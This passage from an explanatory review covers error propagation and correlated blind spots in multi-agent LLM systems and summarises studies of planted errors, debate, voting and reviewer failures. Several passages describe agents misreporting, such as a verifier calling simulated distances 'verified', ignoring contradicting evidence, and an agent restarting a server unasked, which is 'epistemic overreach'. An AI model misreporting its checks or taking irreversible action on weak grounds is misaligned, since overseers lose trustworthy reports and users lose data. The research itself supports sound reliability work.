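In this example, five agents have an adoption rate of 0.1 and a correction rate of 0.3. In a full mesh, each agent reads the other four, so the spectral radius is 4. In a star, the hub reads four workers and each worker reads only the hub. A round trip takes two steps and multiplies the error by 4 × 1, or 2 per step, so the spectral radius is 2. In a two-way chain, the two end agents read one neighbour each and the other three read two, which gives a spectral radius of 1.73.

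| Arrangement of five agents | Spectral radius | Adoption rate × radius | Change per round | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full mesh | 4 | 0.40 | × 1.10 | grows |
| Star | 2 | 0.20 | × 0.90 | dies out |
| Two-way chain | 1.73 | 0.17 | × 0.87 | dies out |

Adding agents affects the three arrangements differently. At these rates, an error grows only when the radius exceeds 3. A mesh of four agents has a radius of 3, so adoption and correction balance, and adding a fifth agent makes an error grow. A star's radius is the square root of the number of workers, so a star needs at least ten workers before an error grows. A two-way chain's radius stays below 2 however long the chain is, so an error in it dies out.

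A wrong claim can grow in this sense without making the whole group wrong. As more agents hold the claim, fewer are left to adopt it. In the mesh, if each agent starts with a 1% probability of holding the claim, that probability rises to about 22% and then levels off.

The condition is also of little use for predicting the first few rounds, when it matters most which agent starts with the claim. Suppose only one agent in the star holds the claim at first, so the average probability is 20%. After one round, the average rises to 22% if that agent is the hub, because all four workers have read the claim, but falls to 16% if it is a worker, because only the hub has. The claim eventually dies out in both cases, but by then a worker that read the hub's message may already have restarted the server.

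### What happens to a planted error

Xie and colleagues tested whether the model fits real agents by giving one of five agents a random code and counting how many agents repeated it over five rounds. They ran each arrangement 20 times and chose the two rates that best reproduced the average curve.

| Arrangement | Fitted adoption rate | Fitted correction rate | Agents repeating the code at the end |
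|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 0.67 | 0.000 | 100% |
| One-way chain | 0.92 | 0.005 | 92% |
| Chain with some links back | 0.85 | 0.020 | 82% |
| Full mesh | 0.37 | 0.025 | 98% |

The correction rates are far below the 0.3 in the worked example. In the fitted mesh, adoption rate times radius is 1.48, about 59 times the correction rate. The ratio is this high partly because the code had no meaning, so the agents had no reason to reject it. The experiment shows how readily agents copy text, but it can't show how often they would correct a wrong diagnosis.

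The adoption rate also depended on the arrangement, so a developer can't measure it in a chain and use the result to predict what would happen in a mesh. The model's curves were close to the observed ones, but this is weak evidence that errors spread the way the model describes, because the model had two adjustable rates and only four rounds left to predict after the first.

The one-way chain shows a more basic limit of the growth condition. The chain's spectral radius is zero because no message returns to an agent that has already passed it on. Under the condition, any error should therefore die out as long as there is some correction, yet 92% of the agents were repeating the code at the end. This doesn't contradict the prediction, because an error can travel down the whole chain before it fades.

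In a pipeline like the shop's, the chance that an error passes every handover is therefore more informative than the spectral radius, because an error can do damage without growing if it reaches the agent that acts. With an adoption rate of 0.92, the log agent's error has a 0.92², or 85%, chance of surviving both handovers to the repair agent.

Xie and colleagues also planted a more realistic error in teams of three or four agents, built with six common multi-agent frameworks. The first agent's instructions included a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved. In five of the frameworks, every agent had adopted the notice by the end of every run. In the sixth, LangChain, an average of 89.2% of agents had adopted it. Some teams included a reviewer, but this did not reliably stop the spread.

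These figures describe what happens after an agent accepts an error, not how often agents make errors. They may overstate how easily an ordinary mistake spreads, because the notice was part of the first agent's instructions, which agents have good reason to trust.

How widely an error spread depended heavily on where it started. In the two frameworks arranged as a star, an error planted in the hub reached 100% adoption, while one that started with a worker reached only 9.7% in LangGraph and 15.9% in CrewAI. In the shop, an orchestrator that asks every worker "which program is leaking memory?" would therefore be more dangerous than a log agent that reports a leak to the orchestrator, because the orchestrator has to accept the log agent's error before the other workers read it.

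Xie and colleagues argue that an error also becomes harder to reverse as agents build on it. A wrong assumption can turn into a design, then code, then the criteria for testing that code. But their evidence is thin. They counted the rounds that contained the error before someone intervened. The count was 1.0 when the intervention came at step two, 2.9 at step four and 3.9 at step six. It would rise with any delay, even if a late correction were as easy as an early one.

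### Predicting the damage from each agent's response

The adoption model gives every agent the same adoption and correction rates. In real systems, these rates differ between agents, and an error can grow or shrink as it passes from one agent to another. For example, the planning agent might turn "possibly a memory leak" into "restart immediately", or it might ask for more evidence.

In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) use a method called REPA (Response-Aware Error Propagation among Agents) to measure how errors spread between agents. They run the same question twice, once normally and once with a planted error, and compare what each agent reads and writes in the two runs. A language model scores the differences from 0 to 1 for four kinds of error: false facts, hallucinated content, misuse of sources and irrelevance to the task.

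They then estimate two things for each agent. The matrix $A_v$ describes how errors in the original material and in other agents' messages change the input of agent $v$. The matrix $M_v$ describes how a change in that input changes the agent's output:

$$\mathbf{x}_v^{\text{in}} = A_v\,\mathbf{f}_v, \qquad \mathbf{x}_v^{\text{out}} = M_v\,\mathbf{x}_v^{\text{in}}$$

The vector $\mathbf{f}_v$ lists the errors that come from the original material and the other agents. The matrices allow one kind of error to lead to another, for instance when a false fact causes an agent to cite a source wrongly.

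With a single kind of error, the matrices are ordinary numbers. Suppose a misleading line in the shop's log file changes the log agent's input by 0.8, and the log agent passes on half of that change, so its diagnosis changes by 0.4. The planning agent also reads a correct report from the metrics agent, so its input changes by only 0.3. If it amplifies that change by a factor of 1.5, the plan changes by 0.45.

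After estimating these numbers from past runs, REPA needs only the size of the original error and the order in which the agents work. It calculates each agent's output in turn, using the result to calculate the next. If an error can reach the end by several routes, REPA adds their contributions. The calculation still works when there is feedback between agents, because REPA treats each agent's turn as a separate step.

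Yu and colleagues tested the method on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several documents, using three Qwen models and six arrangements of agents. They compared its predictions with those of direct regression, which estimates the change in the final output from the original error without accounting for the agents in between.

| Model | Rank correlation, REPA | Rank correlation, direct | Average error, REPA | Average error, direct |
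|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Mean | 0.84 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.25 |

The 0.84 is a Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings, and not the share of failures that REPA predicts. Yu and colleagues ranked the test conditions, such as a factual error given to one agent in a debate, by how much REPA predicted the final output would change, and then by how much it did change. A correlation of 1 means that the two rankings are identical, and 0 means that they are unrelated. In a ranking of five conditions, swapping the first with the second and the third with the fourth gives a correlation of 0.8. Swapping the first with the third and the fourth with the fifth gives 0.5.

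REPA ranks conditions by fragility much better than direct regression does, but it predicts the size of the change only slightly better, with an average error of 0.23 instead of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. Yu and colleagues state that these scores describe responses to planted errors, not the probability that a task fails. A developer could use them to decide which arrangement to inspect first, but not to calculate the expected loss from a wrong restart.

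Part of the gap between 0.84 and 0.47 may arise because REPA took into account where the error entered the workflow, while the direct regression applied the same formula regardless. The entry point had a large effect on accuracy. When all agents that read the shared input received the same factual error, average accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, compared with about 2 to 4 points when only one agent received it. A fairer test would also include the entry point in the direct regression.

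Xie and colleagues found near-total spread when they counted how many agents adopted a claim, whereas Yu and colleagues found that a single agent's error caused only a small loss when they checked whether the final answer was right. These findings can both hold because they measure different outcomes. The other agents in Yu and colleagues' HotpotQA test could also draw on material without the error. In the shop, an error in the log agent's input should do less harm if the planning agent can see the disk graph than if it receives only the log agent's conclusion.

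The measurements behind the correlation may also be biased, because the language model that scored the differences was given details of the planted error, though it was instructed not to treat them as evidence. In a later check, DeepSeek-v4-Pro's scores agreed well with those of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 on factual errors (0.87, where 1 is perfect) and less well on hallucinations (0.60). However, this check used a different scoring method, so it doesn't confirm the earlier measurements.

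REPA's accuracy varied between subjects. Across ten sets of questions, the rank correlation ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, with a mean of 0.81. On photosynthesis, the correlation was 0.82, but the average error was 0.39. On DNA, the correlation was 0.93 and the average error was 0.02. A developer who trusted the predicted sizes after testing REPA on DNA questions could be badly wrong about another subject.

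The same idea can help find where an error began. The agent whose output changed most may only be passing on a problem from another agent. Yu and colleagues therefore subtract the change that an agent's sources would explain and look for the agent with the largest remainder. They tested this by disabling one agent so that it wrote only a placeholder. The method found the disabled agent in 77% of cases, compared with 43% when they picked the agent with the largest change. But a missing report is easier to recognise than a confident wrong diagnosis, so the success rate for ordinary errors could be lower.

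### Chains in which errors shrink

Errors don't always grow or even persist as agents pass on their work. *Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) measured this in 250 chains of two agents and 250 chains of three, using GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3-70B. The agents answered factual questions on ten subjects, from the Roman Empire to machine learning. Each agent received the question and all previous answers, then wrote an updated answer.

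They split every answer into separate claims. Each claim received a score based on its similarity to verified reference facts and on a language model's judgement, and the average over all claims is the answer's hallucination score $h$. For a chain of $L$ agents, the amplification factor is

$$\mathcal{A}_L = \frac{h_L}{h_1}$$

A value above 1 means the last answer has a higher hallucination score than the first, and a value below 1 means it has a lower one, which Jamshidi and colleagues call attenuation.

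In the chains of three, the score fell from 0.422 to 0.272, a factor of 0.644. But factual accuracy, which Jamshidi and colleagues measured separately, also fell slightly, from 78.9% to 76.9%. They interpret this as a tradeoff between removing hallucinations and preserving facts. A cautious agent may delete a correct claim along with a doubtful one.

A falling average doesn't show that anyone corrected the original error. Suppose the log agent makes four claims, and one of them, that there is a memory leak, is wrong. If a wrong claim scores 1 and a right one 0, the average is 0.25. A second agent repeats all four and adds six correct statements about the server. The average falls to 0.10, an amplification factor of 0.4, but the false claim is still in the report and the repair agent can still act on it.

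This also helps explain how a single claim can reach every agent in one study while the average falls in another. Xie and colleagues planted one claim and counted the agents that adopted it. Jamshidi and colleagues planted nothing in these chains and averaged over everything the agents wrote. Both patterns could occur in the same run. Someone who will act on one claim needs to know what happened to that claim, and an improvement in the report as a whole doesn't show that.

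Their mathematical model suggests that adding more agents has limited value even when errors shrink. In a simple version, each agent passes on a share $\alpha$ of the previous hallucination score, and the question itself adds a constant amount $c$, for example because it is ambiguous:

$$h_i = \alpha\,h_{i-1} + c$$

If $\alpha$ is below 1, the score settles at $c/(1-\alpha)$. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $c = 0.1$, it approaches 0.2 however many agents follow. An orchestrator that keeps sending a misleading question would have a similar effect, since each new agent would start from the same false assumption.

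### What the factors 17.2 and 4.4 measure

Kim and colleagues' comparison of agent arrangements is the source of the often-repeated claim that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, while an orchestrator limits this to 4.4 times. The 17.2 figure can't be the ratio of a group's wrong results to a single agent's, because the single agents failed 53.4% of tasks on average, and 17.2 times that would be more than 900%.

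The current version of their paper separates two factors. The task-level factor compares the share of failed tasks, $E$, between a group and a single agent:

$$A^{\text{task}} = \frac{E_{\text{group}}}{E_{\text{single}}}$$

The trace-level factor uses the tokens in the run records to estimate how much extra work coordination failures cause. The figures of 17.2 and 4.4 are trace-level factors. The last column of the table applies the task-level formula to the average success rates that Kim and colleagues report.

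| Arrangement | Trace-level factor | Tasks solved | Task-level factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 46.6% | 1.00 |
| Independent agents | 17.2 | 37.0% | 1.18 |
| Debate | 7.8 | 47.7% | 0.98 |
| Orchestrator | 4.4 | 46.3% | 1.01 |
| Orchestrator with some direct contact between workers | 5.1 | 45.2% | 1.03 |

By this calculation, independent agents fail 18% more often than a single agent, and a group with an orchestrator fails about as often as one. Kim and colleagues put the task-level factor at roughly 1.1 to 1.3, somewhat higher than most of the values in the table, but both estimates are far below 17.2.

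The two well-known numbers remain in the current version, but only as trace-level factors, and the 17.2 is hard to interpret even in that role. The independent agents exchanged no messages, and Kim and colleagues recorded no coordination failures among them, yet this arrangement has the highest estimate of extra work from such failures. The agents also can't have passed errors to each other, because the system only joined their finished outputs.

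Kim and colleagues also found no significant link between the trace-level factor and a group's success after controlling for other features of the arrangements (p = 0.658). They used the same five values of the factor on all six benchmarks, so the test had little chance of separating error amplification from other differences between the arrangements. Higher amplification appeared to do more harm on tasks that a single agent already does well, but this effect was not significant after correcting for multiple tests.

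Their counts of particular mistakes are easier to interpret:

| Type of mistake | Single agent | Independent agents | Debate | Orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicts itself | 12.3–18.7% | 16.8% | 11.5% | 9.1% |
| Calculation drifts from the right value | 20.9–24.1% | 23.2% | 18.3% | 18.3% |
| Leaves out earlier information | 15.8–25.2% | 24.1% | 11.2% | 8.3% |
| Agents misunderstand each other | none | 0% | 3.2% | 1.8% |

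All the rates for independent agents fell within the single-agent range, so working in parallel without contact neither multiplied nor removed these mistakes. Debate and an orchestrator reduced all three kinds of mistake that a single agent can make, especially omissions, but added a few misunderstandings. In the hybrid arrangement, where workers also contacted each other directly, misunderstandings rose to 12.4% and calculation errors to 26.4%.

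The orchestrated groups made fewer mistakes of these kinds but were not more successful overall. They had the same total token budget as a single agent and used part of it to coordinate, which left fewer tokens for the task.

The effect also depends on the task, which the averages don't show. With an orchestrator, failures fell by nearly half (a factor of 0.57) in financial analysis, where agents could research different aspects in parallel, but rose by two thirds (a factor of 1.66) in Minecraft planning, where each step depended on the last. To find the factor for its own server faults, the shop would have to give the same past incidents to a single agent and to the group, and compare how often each gets the diagnosis wrong.

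## Can other agents catch the error in time?

Adding agents makes the shop safer only if at least one of them avoids the log agent's mistake and the group acts on what that agent knows. Both conditions often fail. In a controlled game, three copies of a strong model failed together almost as often as one copy failed alone. In records of failed runs, agents rarely used evidence that contradicted the error, even when they already had it.

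### When shared errors help and when they hurt

Suppose two agents each hold one belief about the server, and each is wrong 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time, and at least one is wrong 36% of the time. If they always err together, both figures are 20%.

Shared errors can help or hurt the shop, depending on the job. They help when the first agent names the faulty machine and the second names the fault, because the repair fails if either is wrong. They hurt when both agents try to back up the waiting orders before a restart, each copying from where it believes the server keeps them, because the shop loses the orders only if both are wrong.

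| Job | Fails when | Failures, independent errors | Failures, fully shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair the right fault on the right machine | either agent is wrong | 36% | 20% |
| Copy the orders before a restart | both agents are wrong | 4% | 20% |

Beaumaster and Schrater use these percentages to show that dependence between errors has a sign. If $q$ is each agent's error rate and $\Delta$ is the amount by which the chance of a double error exceeds $q^2$, then

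$$\Pr(\text{both wrong}) = q^2 + \Delta, \qquad \Pr(\text{at least one wrong}) = 2q - q^2 - \Delta$$

Raising $\Delta$ increases the probability that both beliefs are wrong and reduces the probability that at least one is wrong by the same amount, while accuracy stays at 80%. Beaumaster and Schrater prove a version of this for any number of beliefs, provided that the errors tend to occur together. Sharing errors then helps if each extra wrong belief does less harm when others are already wrong, and hurts if it does more.

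Like the agents copying the orders, a group that relies on its members to catch each other's mistakes fails only when everyone misses the error. Shared errors therefore do the most damage to the arrangement that developers set up for safety.

The card game Hanabi is mostly of this kind in Beaumaster and Schrater's version, which gives each player a hidden hint convention. The group usually loses a player's important cards only if no teammate reads that player's convention correctly. On a scale where full knowledge scores 1, with five lives and beliefs that were right 65% of the time, acting on the beliefs scored 0.09 above doing nothing when errors were independent and 0.24 below it when all observers made the same errors. Someone who knew only the accuracy could not have told these two cases apart. Beaumaster and Schrater prove more generally that if wrong beliefs interact and acting on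 them can do harm, no rule based on accuracy alone makes the right decision for every agent.

### What three observers are worth

Those Hanabi errors were artificial. Beaumaster and Schrater tested how often real language models err together by having them read the opening two rounds of 250 games and infer each player's convention. Every player has three teammates, so three observers judge each convention. The table covers players who had received a hint, since a hint is the only evidence about a player's convention.

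| Three observers | One observer wrong | All three wrong | All three wrong if independent | Effective number of observers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of GPT-5.4-mini | 32% | 16% | 3.4% | 1.64 |
| Copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26% | 13% | 1.8% | 1.54 |
| Copies of Claude Opus 5.5 | 11% | 9% | 0.15% | 1.11 |
| Drawn from four Claude models | 17% | 7.5% | 0.5% | 1.48 |

From GPT-5.4-mini to Opus 5.5, the error rate of a single observer fell by about two thirds, but the chance that all three observers were wrong fell by less than half. If their errors had been independent, that chance would have fallen by more than 95%.

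The effective number of observers is the number of independent observers with the same accuracy that would all fail equally rarely. If each of $n$ observers is wrong with probability $q$, it is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\ln \Pr(\text{all } n \text{ wrong})}{\ln q}$$

For GPT-5.4-mini, the effective number of independent observers is ln 0.158 / ln 0.324 = 1.64. It would be 3 if three observers erred independently and 1 if they always erred together. Three copies of Opus 5.5 were little better than one.

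This can happen because a better model may make fewer random errors but still misread the same cases. Suppose a model always misreads 8% of cases and errs 30% of the time on another 80% of cases. A single copy is wrong in 8% + 24% = 32% of cases, and three copies are all wrong in about 10%. A better model still misreads the same 8%, but errs only 5% of the time on another 60% of cases. A single copy is wrong in 11% of cases, and three copies are all wrong in 8%. The Hanabi results fit this pattern. When one copy of GPT-5.4-mini misread a player who had received a hint, three further copies all did the same 41% of the time. For Opus 5.5, the figure was 78%.

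Longer reasoning did not remove the blind spots. At its highest effort setting, Opus 5.5 used 13 times as many tokens per answer, but its accuracy stayed at 87% in the 125 games tested, and three copies were worth 1.10 observers. Mixing models helped more. Teams drawn from four Claude models had every member wrong less often than teams of three Opus 5.5 copies did, even though the mixed teams' members were less accurate on average.

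All these figures come from one game and one style of prompt. Beaumaster and Schrater swapped the definitions of the two conventions to check whether the labels had caused the shared errors, and three copies were still worth only 1.08 to 1.51 observers. People also share errors. In a forecasting tournament, members of the same team, who could see each other's forecasts, were wrong together more often than members of different teams, but forecasters who had only received the same training were not wrong together more often.

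### Different models, same mistakes

Question sets give similar results for groups of different models. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Voting may still be useful where no test exists to show which model is best.

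*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) studied rough numerical estimates by small language models. Repeated answers from one model varied independently around a wrong value. Different models tended to be wrong on the same questions and in the same direction, with a correlation of 0.83, or 0.60 to 0.69 on measures less sensitive to extreme values. Averaging 14 or 15 models would shrink the bias by a factor of nearly four if their biases were unrelated, but in three of four comparisons it barely shrank.

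*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that redundancy helped more when the versions of a program came from different models. Varying the prompt or the programming language added comparatively little. But no combination was more reliable than the strongest model alone.

If the errors of any two agents have correlation $\rho$, a standard formula from survey statistics, which *Hidden Clones* (2026) applies to groups of models, gives the number of independent votes that $n$ agents are worth:

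$$n_{\text{votes}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

With a correlation of 0.5, three agents count as 1.5 independent votes and a hundred count as 1.98. The value cannot exceed $1/\rho$, which is 2 here. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) derives such a ceiling for panels of models that judge other models' answers. This formula describes how much a vote or an average gains from more members. Beaumaster and Schrater's measure, which describes how often all the agents miss the same thing, is the relevant one for the shop's restart, provided that a single objection is enough to stop it.

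### Testing the deployment instead of the agent

Since accuracy can't show whether acting on an agent's beliefs is safe, Beaumaster and Schrater propose a test called the Blind-Spot Gate. To estimate the benefit of acting, it uses the harm each wrong belief does alone, how the harm changes when two are wrong together, and how often that happens.

$$\text{estimated benefit} = b_0 + \sum_i c_i\,q_i + \sum_{i<j} d_{ij}\,q_{ij}$$

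Here $b_0$ is the benefit if every belief is right. Belief $i$ is wrong with probability $q_i$, and $c_i$ is the change in benefit if only belief $i$ is wrong. Beliefs $i$ and $j$ are both wrong with probability $q_{ij}$, and $d_{ij}$ is the extra change in benefit when both are wrong. The coordinator may act if the estimated benefit is positive.

In the example of the two agents that copy the orders before a restart, the restart saves one hour if the orders survive and loses five if they don't. If only one agent is wrong, the other still saves the orders and no time is lost, so $c_i = 0$. If both are wrong, a gain of one hour becomes a loss of five, so $d_{ij} = -6$. With independent errors, both agents are wrong with probability 0.04, and the restart saves an average of 1 − 0.04 × 6 = 0.76 hours. With fully shared errors, that probability rises to 0.20 and the average falls to 1 − 0.20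 × 6 = −0.2 hours, so the shop should not restart the server, even though both agents are as accurate as before.

The costs come from replaying simulated games with one or two wrong beliefs inserted, and the error rates come from the agent's answers. The agent never has to act during the test. Beaumaster and Schrater compared several rules on 57 pairings of a language model team with a setting. In each of 20 random splits, they used half of the games to make the decision and the other half to check it.

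| Rule for approving a team | Clearly harmful approvals per split | Splits with at least one | Average benefit lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy above the break-even threshold | 3.2 | 20 of 20 | 0.056 |
| Cost of single errors only | 8.6 | 20 of 20 | 0.085 |
| Blind-Spot Gate | 0 | 0 of 20 | 0.021 |
| Trial with the team acting on its beliefs | 0.3 | 4 of 20 | 0.008 |

Counting the harm from single errors but not their interactions was worse than using accuracy, because most of the harm in Hanabi comes from errors that several observers share. The gate's safety came partly from caution, since it turned down 9.3 helpful teams per split, compared with 7.5 for the accuracy rule. An actual trial lost the least benefit, but it requires letting an untested team act. The gate lost less benefit than a trial of 20 or fewer games, but more than a trial of 80 or more.

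Beaumaster and Schrater had developed the gate on these same teams, so its results on other agents are stronger evidence. In the task assignment game, an accuracy criterion rejected all 21 deployments of simple trained classifiers, although most were helpful. The gate approved 19 on average and never approved a clearly harmful one. For a statistical program that inferred Hanabi conventions, the accuracy criterion approved a clearly harmful deployment in 17 of 20 splits, and the gate did so in one.

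That single case contradicted Beaumaster and Schrater's prediction that no split would have a harmful approval. They had preregistered 73 predictions across their study, writing them down before running the tests. Of these, 48 held, 3 held in part, 21 failed and 1 went unscored. Another failed prediction was that shared errors would help in Hanabi with one life, where a single misreading can end the game. Fewer games ended that way when errors were shared, but the agents lost important cards more often, and the two effects cancelled out. A third was that extending the gate to account for three simultaneous errors would improve the estimates in at least 15 of 20 splits. It did so in 6.

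The main findings still hold despite these failures. As predicted, copies erred together, and shared errors hurt with two or more lives. But the gate is still an estimate that accounts only for pairs of errors, and it became unreliable when an agent typically held more than about four wrong beliefs at once. Like the method for estimating the break-even accuracy, it also needs a simulator, which the shop doesn't have.

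### Ninety-five runs that failed

An agent that doesn't share the group's mistake can correct it only if its knowledge changes what the group does. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) looked for such corrections in 95 failed runs from public collections. Most of the tasks were research questions, and most of the groups had an orchestrator or manager with several specialised agents. For each run, Wang and colleagues traced the earliest error that led to the failure.

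| What happened before the run failed | Runs (of 95) |
|---|---|
| Evidence against the error appeared | 68 |
| An agent acted on that evidence | 7 |
| An agent, tool or verifier flagged that something was wrong | 29 |
| A response removed the error completely | 0 |
| A response removed part of the error | 4 |

There was usually time for a correction. In the runs that had numbered steps, the median error occurred 18% of the way through. In 32 of all 95 runs, the contradicting evidence was already available when the error arose. In 41 runs, an agent had the evidence in its input and never mentioned it. In another 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence but carried on unchanged. One verifier noted that some distances to gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

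Flagging a problem did not lead to a repair either. In 34 runs the group responded in some way, usually with a new plan or another attempt. The new plan typically changed the next action but relied on the same belief, so the group ended up in the same loop again. In the shop, an orchestrator might notice that the server is still down and order a second restart, without asking whether there was ever a memory leak.

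The counts are uncertain because a single language model, Claude, annotated the runs and no person checked a sample. In 59% of the runs that already had a human label, the first error Claude identified was within one step of it, but that label marked the decisive mistake, which was not necessarily the earliest. Some groups also had no chance to recover. In one system, Magentic-One, 55% of the 29 runs ended when a content filter crashed the orchestrator and a script printed an answer that no agent had given.

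Above all, the collections contain only failures. A run in which one agent corrected another and the group then succeeded would not appear in them, so 0 out of 95 is not the repair rate of agents in general. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied both successful and failed runs by single agents that operated websites and office software. The agents repaired 725 of 1,403 errors themselves (52%), often within a few steps. The share ranged from 46% to 66% on desktop tasks, depending on the model, and was 33% on web tasks.

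The kind of error probably explains part of the difference. When an agent types a city into the address bar instead of a search form, the next screen shows the mistake, but a wrong diagnosis produces no such signal. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) compared tool faults that produced an error message to one that did not. Agents detected the silent fault 32 percentage points less often and missed it in 41% of trials. The log agent's error would be silent until the restart had erased the orders.

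Pitre and colleagues found at least one error in 91% of 500 debates that ended with the right answer. Reasoning errors appeared in 35% of successful debates and 35% of failed ones. Agents failed to recover from an error in 37% of the successful debates and 94% of the failed ones. This difference is partly a matter of definition, since a debate that ends with the wrong answer has not recovered. But the equal rate of reasoning errors suggests that there are ways to improve such groups besides preventing initial mistakes.

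### Groups that start mostly wrong

Discussion is supposed to correct errors, but it tends to fail when most agents start with a wrong answer. In *One Axis, No Brake* (Hu, 2026), groups of 6 to 24 small language models answered multiple-choice questions, then revised their answers three times after seeing how the others had voted. The ranges below cover repeated runs.

| Question set | Final answer right, group started mostly right | Final answer right, group started mostly wrong |
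|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 71–100% | 0–32% |
| ARC (school science) | 94–100% | 0–36% |

A simple majority vote would also have failed on most questions in the last column, so the low figures aren't evidence that the discussion made the answers worse. But the discussion did remove disagreement. An observer who sees a four-to-two split has a reason to check the answer, and that reason is lost once the group converges on the same wrong answer.

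Hu models the tipping point with two quantities. Let $p$ be the share of agents that start with the right answer and $\mu$ the share of the wrong agents that agree on the most popular wrong answer. If wrong agents are $r$ times as confident as right ones, the right answer starts ahead when $p > \mu r (1-p)$, which gives a tipping point of

$$p^* = \frac{\mu r}{1+\mu r}$$

Hu measured averages of 0.61 for $\mu$ and 0.95 for $r$, so the right answer needs about 37% of the agents. If all wrong agents shared one answer, the right answer would need 49%, so correlated errors make it harder for a correct minority to prevail. The groups did tip toward the right answer near 37%, but the role of confidence in the model is doubtful, because hiding the agents' confidence from each other did not change the outcomes.

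Increasing the number of agents from 6 to 24 made no difference in these tests, and combining different models did not solve the problem either. Mixed groups answered 60% to 66% of TruthfulQA questions correctly, while their best member alone answered 71% to 77% correctly. On the few questions where Hu could track a correct minority, the other agents outvoted it at least 71% of the time.

A developer also cannot simply block harmful changes of answer and allow useful ones. Hu points out that a change is harmful exactly when the agent was right before it, so a filter would have to detect whether the original answer was right. The best signals of this had an AUROC between 0.64 and 0.89, depending on the model and question set. Hu simulated groups in which wrong agents initially outnumbered right ones by at least four to one. With a filter at an AUROC of 0.89, 41% of these groups stayed on the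 wrong answer, and nearly all recovered only when the AUROC reached about 0.96.

The agents in Hu's groups saw vote counts, sometimes with average confidence, but no arguments. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025), three agents exchanged their reasoning over two rounds. The models were small and are now old. The table compares a vote on the first answers with a vote after the debate.

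| Team | Common-sense questions | MMLU (academic knowledge) | School maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT-4o-mini | 75.6% → 74.8% | 81.4% → 82.2% | 94.0% → 94.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B | 66.6% → 65.4% | 57.8% → 63.4% | 86.8% → 90.2% |
| One Llama-3.1-8B and two Mistral-7B | 53.4% → 46.8% | 40.0% → 28.0% | 61.0% → 64.8% |

The weakest of these teams had the largest loss, on MMLU, where its first vote was already wrong 60% of the time. That fits Hu's result, but a low starting point is not the only factor. On common-sense questions, all ten teams that Wynn and colleagues tested lost accuracy, including those that started at 75%, although several losses were within the margin of error. In school maths, six of the ten gained, perhaps because an agent can check another's calculation step by step. Agents gave up no fewer right answers when told that they would score points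 only for correct ones.

### Adding information before agents revise

Hu concludes that a group needs new information before its members revise their answers, because no filter applied afterwards can supply it. A simple change is to avoid showing agents a false consensus. Agents abandoned right answers about 2.2 times as often when every peer they saw gave the same wrong answer as when the peers disagreed. This comparison counts only harmful changes, so it doesn't show whether disagreement among peers also prevents useful ones.

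Hu recommends using retrieved documents or an outside verifier but tested neither. In Pitre and colleagues' debates, retrieval halved the failure rate and reduced premature consensus and persistent wrong framing. Changing the size and structure of the group reduced neither of those two problems. Groups of seven made fewer reasoning errors than groups of three but overrode correct minorities more often.

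The shop therefore needs the disk graph rather than a fourth opinion on the log file, and the graph has to reach an agent that will use it. Wang and colleagues judged that an independent reviewer who read the neglected evidence could have caught the error in 70 of the 95 failed runs. They judged that restoring the agents to their state just before the error would have been enough in only 35, mostly because the same plan would have led to the same mistake. They based these judgements on the records, and nobody has rerun the tasks with such a reviewer. A reviewer that is another copy of the same model may also have the same blind spot.

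## When does a proactive agent help its group, and when does it do harm?

The metrics agent may help the others drop the memory leak theory in time by posting the disk graph before anyone asks for it. But if the log agent restarts the server without being asked, the shop loses its orders. These proactive agents differ in how good their reasons are and in how much the others can undo if they are wrong. Most of the evidence on such differences comes from forecasting sessions, games and simulated workplaces, though some comes from incidents at two technology companies where people acted on an agent's wrong advice.

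### Strong action on weak grounds

*Position* (Kaur, Lyu and Shah, 2026) places proactive behaviour on two scales. The first is the strength of the commitment, which is how far an action changes the world or closes off alternatives. The second is "epistemic legitimacy", which is whether the agent understands the situation well enough to justify the action.

| | Weak commitment | Strong commitment |
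|---|---|---|
| **Good grounds** | observe, ask or suggest | act |
| **Poor grounds** | explore and gather information | "epistemic overreach" |

The log agent's restart is a case of epistemic overreach. Kaur and colleagues argue that developers usually control an agent's autonomy, for instance by limiting which tools it may use without permission. But an agent with the same autonomy can suggest a restart, pause a program or erase a server's memory, and these actions carry very different risks. Their main rule is that the weaker an agent's grounds for an action are, the easier the action must be to reverse.

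Part of this follows from the break-even formula, because the more harm a wrong action does, the more accurate the agent must be. The formula doesn't cover the possibility that an agent's confidence may not reflect the strength of its evidence at all. The log agent could be 95% sure which program is leaking memory without ever having considered the disk, so its confidence would be spread over a list of causes that doesn't include the true one. A strong early action can also destroy the evidence of the mistake, as when the restart clears the memory in which someone could have found the waiting orders.

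Kaur and colleagues present an argument, not an experiment, and they leave open how to measure an agent's grounds for acting. They want evaluators to judge an action by whether it was justified when the agent took it, regardless of the result. By that standard, a restart on the same weak evidence would be overreach even if there had been a memory leak.

### Evidence that nobody asked for

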